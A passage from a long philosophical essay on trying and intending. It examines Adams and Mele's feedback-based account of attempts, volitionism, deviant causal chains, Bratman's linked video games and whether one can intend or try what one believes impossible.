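If nobody had held the patient's arm down, it might well have gone up, and he would have done nothing differently. So if he tried when he failed, it seems he would also have tried if he had succeeded. The same reasoning applies to anyone who raises an arm without difficulty, and many philosophers have concluded that people try to do whatever they do intentionally.

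This sounds wrong at first. Wittgenstein remarked that when he raised his arm, he did not usually try to raise it. The Brains Blog's *Are you trying?* describes someone who toasts a bagel every morning. Slicing the bagel may involve trying, but it would be odd to say that he tries to toast it. Robert Audi likewise held that people may try when they meet resistance but needn't in ordinary situations.

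The usual reply relies on Paul Grice's distinction between what a speaker says and what the speaker suggests by saying it. In *Trying and Mental Causation*, Cleveland illustrates this with someone who eats a whole pizza and reports having eaten half of one. The report is misleading but true, since nobody can eat a whole pizza without eating half. Similarly, "She tried to sign her name" suggests she had difficulty, but it may be true even if she had none.

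Brian O'Shaughnessy points out that "The president is sober this morning" is an odd thing to say out of the blue, but would be the right answer to someone who insisted that the president had been drunk at breakfast. He thinks that, because any action might fail, we can always find a similar setting in which it makes sense to say that the agent is trying. Suppose a neighbour wrongly believes that a driver's battery is flat. As she turns the key, he says that she is trying to start the car. He is right, and he is still right when the engine starts. Jennifer Hornsby defends the same line of argument.

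The Brains Blog objects that the two sentences sound odd for different reasons. The remark about the president hints that he is drunk on other mornings, but nobody would be shocked to learn that a man usually toasts his bagel without trying. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't explain why the neighbour's remark should be false. Arthur Danto has an example that avoids the analogy. I dial Jones's number, fail to reach him, and say that I will try again. I then dial again and get through. The second call was an attempt, since it was the one I had promised, and I did exactly what I had done the first time.

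Trying, in this sense, requires neither effort nor doubt. Someone who gives up after one unanswered call may have tried, though not very hard. Holguín and Lederman say in *Trying without fail* that philosophers now widely accept that people can try to do something while knowing they will succeed. It doesn't follow that one special kind of event occurs whenever anyone tries.

### Intention, trying and feedback

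The philosophers of action Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele developed an account of trying together. In *The Intention/Volition Debate* (1992), they begin by observing that people intend to do things, try to do them and do them. They then ask whether people also *will* to do things, and answer that intention, trying and feedback can fill all the roles that philosophers have given to acts of will.

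In *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action* (1989), Adams and Mele based their model of how intentions work on cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. In a person, the intention provides the setting, perception provides the reading, and bodily movements reduce the difference.

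For example, at seven the driver has a proximal intention to start her car, which sets her hand moving towards the key. The intention also *sustains* her movements, so that she keeps turning the key while the engine coughs, and *guides* them, so that she turns the key further if she hasn't turned it far enough. Adams and Mele say that, strictly speaking, an intention guides and sustains only the bodily movements involved in the action. The driver's intention controls the engine only by controlling her hand. She follows her progress by hearing and touch, and lets go of the key when she hears the engine running.

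Trying to start the car is this intention taking effect in the normal way. It differs from having the intention, which might not yet have had any effect, and it isn't a separate act between the intention and the movement. In *Let me go and try*, Ludwig classes Adams and Mele's view among those on which trying is a real process. As he describes their view, the process sometimes extends to the body's movements, and perhaps beyond the body, and when it succeeds it is identical with the action it aims at. So if the engine starts, the driver's trying to start the car *is* her starting it. If the battery is flat, the same kind of process ends without the engine starting.

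In James's patient, the process stops even earlier. His intention has its usual first effects in his nervous system, and perhaps in his muscles, but his arm doesn't move. Those first effects are enough for him to have tried to move it.

The model can also explain why the patient is so surprised. Adams and Mele distinguish two kinds of feedback. Sight and feeling show what a limb is doing, so they can reveal an error in time to correct it. The nervous system may also keep a copy of the command it sends, but the copy is the same whether or not the limb moves as commanded. With his eyes shut and no feeling in his arm, the patient's only feedback would be the copy of the command.

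Adams and Mele criticise Searle for leaving out error-correcting feedback. On Searle's theory, an intention in action causes the arm to rise, but the theory includes nothing that adjusts the arm on the way up. He therefore faces the old objection that a movement that runs its course once launched is no longer under the person's control. On Adams and Mele's model, an intention sets the goal, and information about progress comes from perception rather than from the intention.

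Ludwig denies that there is a process of trying for Adams and Mele to analyse. On his view, "She tried to open the door" is short for a sentence of the form "She did such-and-such with the intention of opening the door". He points out that we can speak of someone's violent opening of a door, or of several openings, but not of a "violent trying to open" it or of several "tryings to open" it. This is some evidence that "try" doesn't name a kind of event, but Adams and Mele need not say that it does. They can agree that different things go on in different attempts and still ask what connects these things to the person's goal. Ludwig's formula contains the phrase "with the intention of", and their account proposes what makes that phrase apply.

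### When an attempt begins and ends

An attempt begins when a proximal intention starts to have its normal effects. A distal intention isn't enough. Adams and Mele imagine that Benny intends today to raise his arm at noon tomorrow. They say this intention could cause him to try to raise his arm now, but only deviantly, perhaps because he broods about tomorrow until he gets confused about the time. Its normal effects today are that he makes preparations or avoids making other plans for noon.

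The restriction to proximal intentions also helps distinguish attempts from preparations. Ludwig discusses an example of Ulrike Heuer's, in which someone buys a can of paint with the intention of painting her house but isn't yet trying to paint it. To get this result, Ludwig has to read "with the intention of" narrowly, so that it covers only steps that belong to the painting itself. Adams and Mele can say that in the shop her proximal intention is to buy paint, while her intention to paint the house is still distal. There may be no exact moment at which it becomes proximal, so it may be unclear whether she is already trying to paint the house when she prises the lid off the can, but the everyday notion of trying is no more exact.

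Not everything that an intention causes is part of the attempt. In another of Adams and Mele's examples, Dave intends to rise, and a mind-reader detects his intention. The intention causes a thought in the mind-reader, but causing that thought isn't part of Dave's trying to rise, because he doesn't know that anyone is reading his mind. They add that it would be different if he had formed the intention partly to give the mind-reader that thought.

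Success doesn't by itself end an attempt. If the engine is so quiet that the driver doesn't hear it start, she may keep turning the key, still trying to start a car that is already running. Adams and Mele say that such cases pose no difficulty for their account. The attempt continues because the driver hasn't received the feedback that would end it. She might also stop because she gives up, in which case she no longer has the intention. On their model, as on Myles Brand's, a proximal intention lasts as long as it is guiding the action and the person is monitoring the result.

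### Whether we still need volitions

According to Cleveland, volitions are attractive because someone can believe that she should act, want to act and even intend to act, and still do nothing. It seems that she must also *will* her body to move. Gilbert Ryle made this idea unpopular by asking its defenders how many acts of will they perform when they recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards.

Interest in volitions revived in the 1970s, partly because cases like that of James's patient seemed to offer better evidence for them. People with a newly paralysed limb sometimes insist that they tried to move it. Since nothing moved, their trying seems to have been purely mental. And since people with healthy limbs apparently do the same thing but succeed, every bodily action seems to begin with such a mental act. Hugh McCann, the defender of the Simple View, was a leading figure in this revival. According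 to Ludwig, McCann holds that in trying to move a paralysed limb, a person intentionally performs a volition, though in other attempts the person may intentionally do something else.

Adams and Mele accept that the paralysed person tried but see no need for an act of will. On their account, a proximal intention gets the body moving. The paralysed person shares with everyone else the effects of that intention, however far they reach. Feedback explains how people control their movements once they are under way. A volition that did all of this would only be intention, trying and feedback under one name.

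A volitionist could answer that the paralysed person's trying *is* a volition, and that Adams and Mele have only renamed it. But a volition is supposed to be something the person does in addition to intending, and Adams and Mele require nothing more once the intention takes effect. Ludwig gives a reason to prefer the simpler account. If a person can perform an act of will without first willing to perform it, it is hard to see why he can't raise his arm without first willing to raise it. Ludwig adds that he has never noticed himself intending to perform an act of will, though people generally know what they intend.

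Cleveland objects instead that volitionists model ordinary cases of trying on a strange one. A baseball player who tries to steal second base does so by running, and nobody would look inside his head for the attempt. Adams and Mele can largely agree, since on their view an ordinary attempt includes the movements.

Carl Ginet's *On Action* (1990) challenges the account more directly. Ginet thinks that a voluntary movement could occur spontaneously, without any distinct desire or intention, even an intention to try, and still be an action. If so, a person can act without the first member of Adams and Mele's trio. They could reply that an intention may arise together with the movement, as a defender of the Simple View would say about someone who suddenly catches a ball. To rule out cases in which a volition causes a matching movement by accident, Ginet also requires a standing mechanism that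 makes the movement match the volition. Adams and Mele answer that if this requirement works, we could state it just as well in terms of proximal intentions.

Other critics, who don't defend volitions, doubt that actions always need a proximal intention. *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, a reply to Mele, argues that other states can trigger at least some types of intentional action. In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, Bratman suggests that beliefs and desires may be enough to explain the purposive behaviour of animals that don't plan, such as cats. In *Desiring to Try*, Mele says he has claimed that animals and infants try to do things. If a cat is trying to catch a mouse, and trying is an intention taking effect, then the cat has an intention. Bratman wouldn't agree, because he explains intentions by their place in plans. For their account to apply to the cat, Adams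 and Mele need a thinner notion of intention, as a state that sets a goal and controls movements until the animal reaches the goal or gives up.

### Intending to get up and staying in bed

In *Intention and Volition*, Zhu (2004) defends the volitional theory and examines Adams and Mele's argument against it. He draws on James and on psychologists' research into action slips, in which people do something other than what they intended. Such slips suggest that someone can have an intention that isn't controlling what she does.

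Asarnow gives an even simpler case in *On Not Getting Out of Bed*. You wake up late and decide to get up immediately. You aren't paralysed, you don't change your mind, and you know what you intend. But you are lazy, and you lie there for some minutes. Asarnow calls this "execution failure". John Broome thinks it is impossible, because intending to do something is being disposed to do it, and people do what they are disposed to do unless something prevents them. On his view, you didn't really intend to get up. Asarnow answers that you can have a genuine disposition and still not act on it, and that he seems to have been in this position many times.

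As Asarnow says, you don't even seem to be *trying* to get up. Adams and Mele's account gives this result, because your intention hasn't begun to have its normal effects. A simpler account, on which trying to get up is just having a proximal intention to get up, has trouble here because it implies that you are trying all along. Another, on which trying is taking some bodily step towards getting up, implies that you aren't trying, but it also implies that someone whose whole body is paralysed isn't trying when they strain to move.

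Adams and Mele don't explain why the intention to get up has no effect. A volitionist can answer that you haven't willed yourself to get up, but Asarnow shows that this may only postpone the problem. If willing merely disposes people to act, someone could will herself to get up and still lie there because she wants so much to stay in bed. Volitionists would need to show that willing is tied more closely to movement than intending is, and Asarnow thinks this would not be easy. Until they do, the desire to stay in bed seems enough to explain why the intention has no effect, without supposing that an act of will is missing.

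### Deviant causal chains

The account relies heavily on the requirement that the intention take effect in the *normal* way. The waiter who meant to knock over a stack of glasses staggered into it because his intention unnerved him. In Davidson's best-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought of letting go so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber didn't let go intentionally, and he doesn't seem to have been trying to let go either.

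Feedback helps to explain why the climber doesn't count as trying to let go of the rope. His state of mind caused his fingers to open, but it wasn't guiding them. If the rope had caught on his glove, that state wouldn't have led him to work it free, whereas if he had been trying to let go, he would have shaken his hand until the rope dropped.

In the case of Betty and the hornets, the causal chain goes wrong later, after she has fired at Jughead and missed. She was trying to kill him, because her intention controlled her aiming and pulling the trigger. Only the route from the shot to his death was accidental. The account is therefore plausible on both examples, since it implies that the climber made no attempt and that Betty made one but got the result she wanted by luck.

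In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) thinks that deviant chains trouble us because the agents in them lack control. If action requires control, and control is more than having the right causes, then theories that define action entirely by its causes are false. Di Nucci admits that we can't conclude this from our intuitions alone, because a causal theory might be able to explain control in its own terms. Adams and Mele try to give such an explanation. On their model, the intention starts the movement and continues to shape it until it ends.

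In 1994, Mele and Paul Moser published a similar definition, which doesn't satisfy Di Nucci. It requires, among other things, that the agent be "suitably" guided by a plan that is part of her intention. Critics can fairly ask what "suitably" and "normal" mean.

Causing a movement "in the right way" can't just mean causing it through the usual nerves. Suppose a nerve in a patient's arm has been cut, and an assistant holds two wires together to bridge the gap. When the patient raises his arm, the signal travels by an unusual route that depends on someone else's action. But the patient still seems to be the one raising his arm, since he can slow, stop or redirect it.

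Responsiveness to feedback, which Adams and Mele appeal to, is a better test than anatomy. It deals well with nervous waiters and climbers, but less well with cases in which a second agent carries out the first one's intentions. Suppose a neuroscientist reads the patient's intentions and, whenever she approves of them, moves his arm for him and corrects it if it strays. The arm's movements match his intention and change when his intention does, but it isn't clear that he is the one raising his arm.

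### Frankfurt's coasting driver

Harry Frankfurt proposed in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it happens, not because of what came before it. In his example, a driver is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver never touches the controls because he is happy with its speed and direction. The car's movement is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to step in. Frankfurt extends the idea to animals, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he discusses a spider that controls the movements of its legs.

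Adams and Mele agree with Frankfurt that correction matters, and they can accept that the driver needn't actually correct anything. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature even while the temperature is right and the heating is off. But Mele thinks that control requires states of mind that act as causes. Di Nucci denies this, and suggests that we might understand the driver's guidance as an ability or disposition to intervene.

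The coasting driver is a weaker counterexample to the causal view than he first appears. He is satisfied with the car's speed, so he must want it to stay within some range. If it left this range, he would brake because of what he wanted. It is natural to say that the same state of mind explains why he leaves the brake alone now.

Frankfurt also has to say what makes guidance the person's own. The pupils of someone's eyes adjust to the light, and they would compensate for interference, but the person isn't guiding them. Frankfurt attributes these adjustments to a mechanism that we can't identify with the person, which describes the difference without explaining it. *Reasons and Action Explanation* argues that the problem of how an agent guides what she does affects every theory of action, including those that don't define action by its causes.

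Frankfurt's view may still be better for spiders, since it doesn't require them to have intentions. But trying is always trying *to do* something. To know what the coasting driver is trying to do, we need to know what goal he would be correcting the car towards, and his readiness to intervene has to include that goal. On Adams and Mele's account, the goal comes from his intention.

### One hand in the video game

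In Bratman's linked games, the player has a proximal intention of some kind when the games begin. This intention sets his left hand moving, and feedback from seeing target 1 corrects the attempt and ends it. The player corrects his attempt many times a second, which the patient with the anaesthetised arm had no chance to do.

The right hand has its own loop of movement and correction, which depends on seeing target 2. This gives Adams and Mele a good reason to count two attempts, since an error for one hand isn't an error for the other. But the second attempt, unlike the first, ends because the player has seen the other missile hit target 1. Something must therefore connect the two loops, presumably an intention or plan that covers the whole game.

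The account so far doesn't specify what the player intends in moving the left hand. The intention might be to hit target 1, or it might be to hit one target or the other, in which case the same intention moves both hands. Either intention could start the left hand moving, keep it moving and combine with what the player sees to guide it. Bratman's idea of motivational potential allows for the second possibility.

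Adams and Mele's 1989 paper discusses Gilbert Harman's sniper, who fires at the enemy knowing that the shot will alert them to his presence. Harman claims that the sniper alerts them intentionally without intending to. Adams and Mele reply that even if this is right, the sniper still acts on an intention, presumably the intention to shoot. But the sniper isn't trying to alert anyone, while Bratman's player is trying to hit target 1, and his hand keeps steering the missile towards that target alone. One might think that a state that sets this goal for his hand is already an intention to hit target 1. Adams and Mele themselves disagree about whether trying to do something requires intending to do it, a dispute that, as Mele acknowledges, they avoid in their joint 1992 paper.

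## Whether a person can try to do something without intending to do it

Adams and Mele jointly propose that an attempt is a proximal intention taking effect in the normal way. When Bratman's player steers a missile at target 1, he might intend to hit the target or only to try to hit it. If every attempt to hit a target involves an intention to hit it, the player has two intentions that he knows he can't carry out together, and he needs both to get the better chance of the reward. If an intention to try is enough, he can intend to try for each target and carry out both intentions.

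### Where Adams and Mele disagree

Adams holds that trying to do something involves intending to do it, and that people try to do whatever they do intentionally. Together, these claims imply the Simple View, because someone who hits a target intentionally must have tried to hit it, and therefore must have intended to hit it.

Mele thinks a person can try to do something without intending to do it. He and Adams argued about this in several papers in the early 1990s, partly over Mele's example of a man called Belton who is working on a chess problem. Belton wants to try to solve it, perhaps because someone is paying him for an honest attempt, but he doesn't care whether he succeeds and thinks he probably won't. Mele expects Adams to say that Belton is settled on doing his best to solve the problem, and that this is enough for intending to solve it. Mele disagrees. He thinks that nobody intends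 to do what he believes he probably won't do, and that an intention to do something includes some motivation to do it. Belton meets neither condition, since he expects to fail and doesn't care about succeeding.

With Mele's belief condition, the argument against the Simple View would not need Bratman's linked machines. A player with a 30 per cent chance of hitting a single target presumably believes that he will probably miss. On Mele's condition he doesn't intend to hit it, so if he hits it intentionally, the Simple View is false. But the condition has the problem Bratman raised for a similar proposal, since it could allow someone to intend each of two unrelated things without intending both.

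Mele's argument from Belton's indifference is firmer. Adams, in *Trying, Desire, And Desiring to Try*, maintains that nobody can try to do something without wanting to do it, or even want to try without wanting to succeed. He points out that Belton would stop making chess moves once he had reached his goal, and that stopping then is a sign of a satisfied desire. But Belton would also stop if he only wanted to make an honest attempt, because once he had solved the problem there would be nothing left to attempt.

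Mele argues in *Intending and Trying* that Bratman and Raimo Tuomela, another philosopher of action, are each partly right and partly wrong in their dispute about intention and trying.

### Why an attempt might need an intention to succeed

"I'm trying to hit the target, but I don't intend to" sounds close to a contradiction. That may be because "I don't intend to" usually means "I intend not to", just as "I don't want to go" usually means the speaker wants to stay away. Trying to hit a target while intending *not* to hit it would be strange on anyone's view. But the player would sound fairly sensible if he said, "I'm trying to hit this one, but I have no intention either way about which one I hit."

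Adams's more substantial argument concerns what makes an action an attempt at one thing rather than another. Suppose Dave throws out a packet of cigarettes. He may be trying to quit smoking, or he may be protesting against the manufacturer and about to change brands. Adams says that throwing out the packet is part of an attempt to quit only if Dave does it because he wants to quit. In Kolodny's example, Captain Cook follows instructions for throwing a boomerang but isn't aiming at his own hat. Even if the throw would bring the boomerang back to the hat, Cook isn't trying to hit it.

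These examples show that an attempt to do something needs a state of mind directed at doing it. Describing that state as an intention to *try* to do it would be circular, because it would use the idea of trying to explain what trying is. Bratman can avoid this circle by describing the player's intention without mentioning trying. Perhaps the player intends to keep steering the left missile towards target 1 until he has hit something. This intention is about target 1, it explains what his left hand is doing, and it is consistent with a similar intention about target 2.

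Adams could answer that the player steers towards target 1 *in order to hit it*, and that this just means he intends to hit it. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis give a reason to doubt this in *Essentially Intentional Action*. They describe a sleepwalker, David, who pulls at the locked door of his sister's room. In one sense he is trying to open it, because he is pulling the handle in order to open it. But he has no idea what he is doing, and if his sister complains the next morning, he can truthfully say that he wasn't trying to open her door, because he was sleepwalking. They conclude that "try" has a weaker sense, which requires only acting for a purpose, and a stronger sense, which requires doing so intentionally. Bratman's player is trying in both senses. Still, if David can pull the handle in order to open the door without intending to open it, then acting in order to do something isn't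 the same as intending to do it.

Gideon Yaffe, a philosopher of law who criticises Bratman in *Attempts* (2010), thinks an attempt requires more than a purpose. Duff's *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts* sets out Yaffe's theory, which Yaffe calls the Guiding Commitment View. On this view, a person attempts a crime if and only if he is committed to every element of the crime and these commitments guide him. He is committed to an element if it is part of what he intends, or if it would come about if his intention played its proper causal role.

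Yaffe's view rules out Bratman's description of the video-game player. If the player intends only to try to hit target 1, hitting it is not part of what he intends, and his intention can play its proper role even if the missile misses. He therefore isn't committed to hitting target 1, so he isn't trying to hit it. The same is true if he intends to hit one target or the other, because hitting target 2 would carry out that intention.

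The criminal law gives some support to Yaffe. Duff explains that people can commit some crimes recklessly, but are typically guilty of *attempting* a crime only if they intended to commit it. A gunman might play Bratman's game with two people as the targets, firing at each while knowing that he can't kill both. If Bratman is right and the gunman is rational, he doesn't intend to kill either one in particular. Under a literal reading of a law that requires an intention to kill the particular victim, he would then not be guilty of attempting to murder either. This is hard to accept, although one could also conclude that the law should require less than an intention in Bratman's sense.

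Duff objects that Yaffe's view counts too many things as attempts. Suppose a man decides to rob a shop and wants to get fit first. An advertisement has convinced him that a breakfast cereal will help, so he decides to go out and buy some, and he struggles with a jammed wardrobe door to get his shoes. His commitment to the robbery already guides what he does, so on Yaffe's view he is already trying to rob the shop. Yaffe accepts that a court should not convict him, on the grounds that the evidence is too weak. Duff thinks the man is only preparing, and that it would be false to say he was trying to rob a shop. Duff's objection doesn't help Bratman, because Duff grants that commitment and guidance may well be necessary for an attempt and denies only that they are sufficient.

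### Pushing a wall and playing a fragile friend

Holguín and Lederman argue in *Trying without fail* that people can try to do things that they don't intend to do, don't want to do and don't even think possible. Suppose you are certain that you can't push over a brick wall. You might still try, for exercise or to show the manufacturer's shareholders how strong the wall is. You don't intend to push it over, and if its fall would destroy a priceless work of art, you may strongly want it to stay up.

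Several philosophers, including Adams, deny that people in such cases are trying. McGinn, in *Trying*, says that a person who believes it is impossible to jump to the moon can't try to do it. Such a person can only try to jump part of the way, or give the impression of trying. Mele was also unpersuaded by the similar case of a woman who hammers at a prized shatterproof object to prove that it won't shatter, so his disagreement with Adams doesn't depend on impossible tasks.

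Holguín and Lederman reply that if the wall unexpectedly fell, it would be strange for you to explain that you had only been acting as if you were trying. The demonstration would also be a fraud if you had only pretended to push, since even a weak wall could survive that. They add that nobody who is sure he can't push over a wall would say he has decided to push it over, though he might say he will act as if he had. If people used "try" loosely to mean "act as if trying", we would expect them to use "decide" just as loosely, but they don't.

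The example of pushing the wall for exercise isn't very convincing, because you may be trying only to push against it as hard as you can. Pushing it as a demonstration is harder to explain away, since an honest test requires you to do whatever you would do if you wanted the wall to fall. Even here, Adams could say that you are trying to apply as much force as possible where the wall is most likely to give way. It isn't obvious how to decide between that description and the claim that you are trying to make the wall fall.

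Holguín and Lederman's chess example avoids this problem because success is possible. You are playing a friend who has a 99 per cent chance of beating you. She would be devastated to lose, but just as devastated if she noticed you holding back, and she is good at noticing. You enjoy playing and don't care about winning for its own sake. Trying your hardest carries a 1 per cent chance of winning and hurting her, but holding back will almost certainly hurt her. So you should try your hardest to win, while hoping to lose. Holguín and Lederman find it clear that you don't intend to win. They also note that Hornsby used a version of Bratman's video game to argue that people can try without wanting to succeed.

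Adams might point out that you choose every move aiming at checkmate. If that isn't intending to win, it is at least very similar. If your friend left her king exposed, you would have to deliver checkmate, since she would notice if you spared her. You would then know exactly what your move would do, and it would be natural to say that you intended to win.

Earlier in the game, though, the difference between trying to win and intending to win seems real. Someone who intended to beat her might study her old games the night before, or suggest playing late in the evening when she is tired. You wouldn't do either, because you want her to win and need only play honestly once the game has begun. The aim of winning guides your moves but not your plans outside the game, which fits Bratman's view that intentions have a role in larger plans. The example also gives Bratman what he needs to answer Adams,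 another case, besides the video game, in which someone seems to try without intending to succeed.

### Trying to try

The main thesis of *Trying without fail* is that trying to try to do something is the same as trying to do it. This is relevant to whether an intention to try can produce an attempt.

Suppose someone asks whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind, and you answer, "No, but I tried to try." If you stared at the rock, screwed up your face and imagined it rising, it is hard to see what more trying to lift it would have required. So anyone who tries to try seems to succeed in trying. And if someone advises you to try to try something impossible, such as moving a wall, you can follow the advice by pushing at the wall. So anyone who tries also seems to be trying to try. McGinn rejects the idea of trying to try because he thinks that people can attempt only actions and that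 trying isn't one. Holguín and Lederman reply that we can understand and follow the advice, however oddly it is worded.

Holguín and Lederman use "try" in a very permissive sense, in which someone who bought plane tickets to Nepal before a pandemic cancelled the trip can count as having tried to climb Everest. In this sense, Duff's would-be robber may already be trying to rob the shop when he pulls at the wardrobe door. Holguín and Lederman say they are not concerned with the legal notion of an attempt.

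If trying to do something required intending to do it, their thesis would be in danger. Belton could intend to try to solve his problem without intending to solve it. If he acted on that intention, he would be trying to try to solve the problem, but he would not be trying to solve it, because he would lack the required intention. Adams can avoid this result by denying that anyone can want to try without wanting to succeed, since Belton could then not intend only to try. But Adams would then have to deny what seems obvious, that Belton wants to try and doesn't care how it turns out.

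The thesis that trying to try is just trying also removes a difficulty for Bratman. On Adams and Mele's account, an intention to try to hit target 1 would seem, when it took effect, to produce an attempt to *try* to hit target 1 rather than an attempt to hit it. If the thesis is true, these attempts are the same. The player can then intend to try to hit target 1, and when that intention takes effect in the normal way, he is trying to hit target 1.

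Holguín and Lederman also think that people always try intentionally, since it would be bizarre to say that you tried to do something by accident. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis accept this only for the stronger sense of "try", because of the sleepwalker case. If they are right about that sense, the Simple View implies that everyone who tries, in that sense, to hit a target intends to try to hit it, but not that they intend to hit it.

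### Intending what one believes impossible

The wall creates a problem for anyone who finds all three of these claims plausible:

1. A person can try to do something that he believes to be impossible.
2. A person who tries to do something intends to do it.
3. Nobody can intend to do something that he believes to be impossible.

Three claims can't all be true: that people can try to do what they believe impossible, that trying to do something requires intending to do it, and that people can't intend to do what they believe impossible. Adams and McGinn reject the first, and Holguín and Lederman reject the second. Kirk Ludwig accepts the second but argues against the third in *Impossible Doings* (1992).

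In one of Ludwig's cases, a driver's car is blocking an angry neighbour. The driver believes the battery is dead, but he tries to start the car to pacify the neighbour. Ludwig thinks the driver also intends to start it.

Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, adds the example of an office worker who has never played softball and is sure that he can't hit a ball 50 metres. A friend insists that he could if he tried. To prove her wrong, he swings as hard as he can, and the ball travels 55 metres. He can do this consistently, so it wasn't an accident. Ludwig says that the worker hit the ball over 50 metres intentionally, and that the Simple View therefore implies that he intended to.

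Someone who doubts the Simple View can use the same example against it. If the office worker hit the ball that far intentionally, and nobody can intend what he believes is impossible, then he did something intentionally that he didn't intend. As with Davidson's carbon copier, whether one rejects the Simple View or the belief requirement on intention depends on which one was already more willing to give up.

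Ludwig also discusses Lawrence Sargent Hall's short story "The Ledge", in which a fisherman and two boys lose their boat and are stranded on a rock as the tide rises. The fisherman wedges his legs into a crevice and holds his son on his shoulders. On Ludwig's reading, the fisherman knows they will both drown, but he still tries to save his son and intends to. Unlike the man at the wall, he wants more than anything to succeed. But he also tells his son to kick off his boots and swim for an island if he himself falls. He may say this only to comfort the boy, or he may still have some hope. Ludwig's reading is plausible, though the story doesn't clearly show that the fisherman believes rescue is impossible.

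If Ludwig is right that the fisherman is not irrational, Bratman has a further problem. On Ludwig's reading, the fisherman has an intention that violates strong consistency by itself. Anyone who thinks the fisherman is rational should therefore doubt whether strong consistency always applies.

### Adams's objection and Ludwig's reply

Adams objects that if people could try to do what they believe impossible, almost anything could count as an attempt at anything. Ludwig illustrates the worry with the example that typing a summary of his paper might count as trying to fly across the Atlantic. Adams explains that it doesn't, because an activity counts as trying to do something only if an intention to do that thing causes the activity in the right way and the person doesn't believe it has no chance of success.

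Ludwig answers that these conditions are not sufficient. Suppose the batter intends to hit the ball 50 metres but merely holds the bat out. Even if he thinks there is a tiny chance that the ball will bounce off it and travel that far, he isn't trying to hit it 50 metres. Ludwig proposes that, to be trying, the batter must think of what he is doing as *designed* to bring about the result. He compares this with a badly made wrench, which may be unable to turn a bolt but is still a wrench because it is close enough to one that works, whereas a steel sphere from the same factory is not a defective wrench.

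Someone can try to start a car by turning the key even if he thinks the battery charge is too low, because little would have to be different for this to work. If he thinks the car has no engine, turning the key may not count as trying. Sending 30 dollars to UNICEF can be an attempt to end world hunger for someone who has accepted a challenge to try, but making coffee can't. Ludwig admits that this gives no sharp boundary between trying and not trying, but he thinks there is also no sharp boundary between what counts as a wrench and what doesn't.

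He adds that trying to do something normally requires choosing the available means you believe to be most effective. Someone who has 30 minutes to get to a lecture and could easily drive isn't trying to arrive on time if she walks, unless she has some other reason not to drive. Holguín and Lederman disagree. In their example, a wall has a weak section that would give way at a touch and a strong section that you know you can't move. You might try to push the wall over at the strong section to show that only the weak one is vulnerable. An excellent tennis player can also try to beat a weak opponent with the wrong hand.

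In the linked games, playing for both targets may reduce the player's chance of hitting target 1. He isn't doing everything he could to hit target 1, but nobody would conclude that he isn't trying. Ludwig can allow for this, because the player has a good reason to play both games. But Ludwig explains his principle by saying that trying requires intending, which requires a commitment to effective means. The player willingly gives up some of his chance at target 1, as we would expect if he were committed to getting the reward rather than to hitting that target.

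### Experiments on impossible intentions

In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2021) tested whether people who aren't philosophers think someone can intend to do what they believe is impossible. In the first experiment, 540 Americans each read one of five stories, several of them based on philosophers' examples. The stories were about a captured soldier facing torture, a lifeguard with a drowning swimmer, a heroin addict resisting his cravings, a physicist working on a proof, and a man whose broken-down car was blocking his neighbour's. Each story had one version in which the character believed that success was possible and another in which the character said it was impossible but promised to do it anyway.

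Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character intended to do it. The average was 6.32 when the character thought success was possible and 5.25 when the character thought it was impossible, so even those who read the impossible version mostly agreed.

The second experiment used only the story about the physicist, Sabrina. Some participants chose between saying that she intended to solve the proof and saying that she didn't. Others chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends". In the third experiment, everyone chose from the second pair of answers, and the story added that Sabrina cancelled all her other work to concentrate on the proof.

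| Experiment and choice of answers | Sabrina thinks the proof impossible | Sabrina thinks the proof possible |
|---|---|---|
| Second: intends, or doesn't intend | 94% said she intends | 100% |
| Second: actually intends, or only tells herself so | 46% | 92% |
| Third: actually intends, or only tells herself so, after cancelling other work | 82% | 96% |

Buckwalter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of intention allows people to intend what they believe impossible. They suggest that participants in the second experiment were reluctant to attribute an irrational intention to Sabrina without strong evidence, and that her behaviour in the third experiment provided that evidence.

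But her behaviour is also evidence about her beliefs. Someone who gives up all her other work for a proof probably thinks, despite what she says, that she might find it. The researchers excluded participants who answered incorrectly about what Sabrina believed. In the third experiment this removed 19 of 159 participants, leaving 60 who had read the impossible version and 80 who had read the possible one. If the groups began at about the same size, nearly all of those excluded had read that she thought the proof impossible but answered that she thought it possible. Others may have answered correctly while still suspecting that she had some hope. Buckwalter and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to accept that something is completely impossible.

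The wording of the stories also matters, because every character who believes success is impossible also says "I will", which is how people ordinarily express an intention. Most participants probably took this into account.

The results count against treating claim 3 as an obvious truth about the word "intend", and so weaken one argument that people at the wall try without intending. They don't bear directly on the chess example, because the characters all have reasons to want success, while the chess player wants to lose. Buckwalter and colleagues also say that their results don't show whether impossible intentions are rational, which is what Bratman's argument depends on.

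### The player's reasons for trying

Holguín and Lederman propose an explanation for why trying and intending usually go together. In their examples, the reasons for trying are not reasons for succeeding. Pushing at the wall gives you exercise whether or not it falls, and playing hard protects your friend's feelings only as long as you lose. For ordinary cases, they therefore tentatively suggest that if a rational person tries to do something, and all his reasons for trying are also reasons for doing it, then he believes that he might succeed, wants to succeed and intends to.

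This principle is a problem for Bratman. The player tries to hit target 1 because hitting it would win him the reward, and that is also a reason for hitting it. The same is true of target 2. So if the player is rational, the principle implies that he intends to hit each target, which Bratman denies.

Playing both games raises the player's chance of the reward, but trying to hit target 1 raises it only because he might hit the target. Unlike the chess player, he would have no reason to try if success were worthless to him. He therefore has no separate reason for trying, though Bratman might say that the higher chance of the reward is one.

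To keep his argument, Bratman must therefore claim that the principle has an exception when a person makes two attempts that he knows can't both succeed. The chess example shows at most that someone can try to win without intending to, which would make Adams's general claim false. It doesn't show that the video-game player tries to hit target 1 without intending to, because he has every reason to want to hit it.

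## What the player might have instead of two intentions

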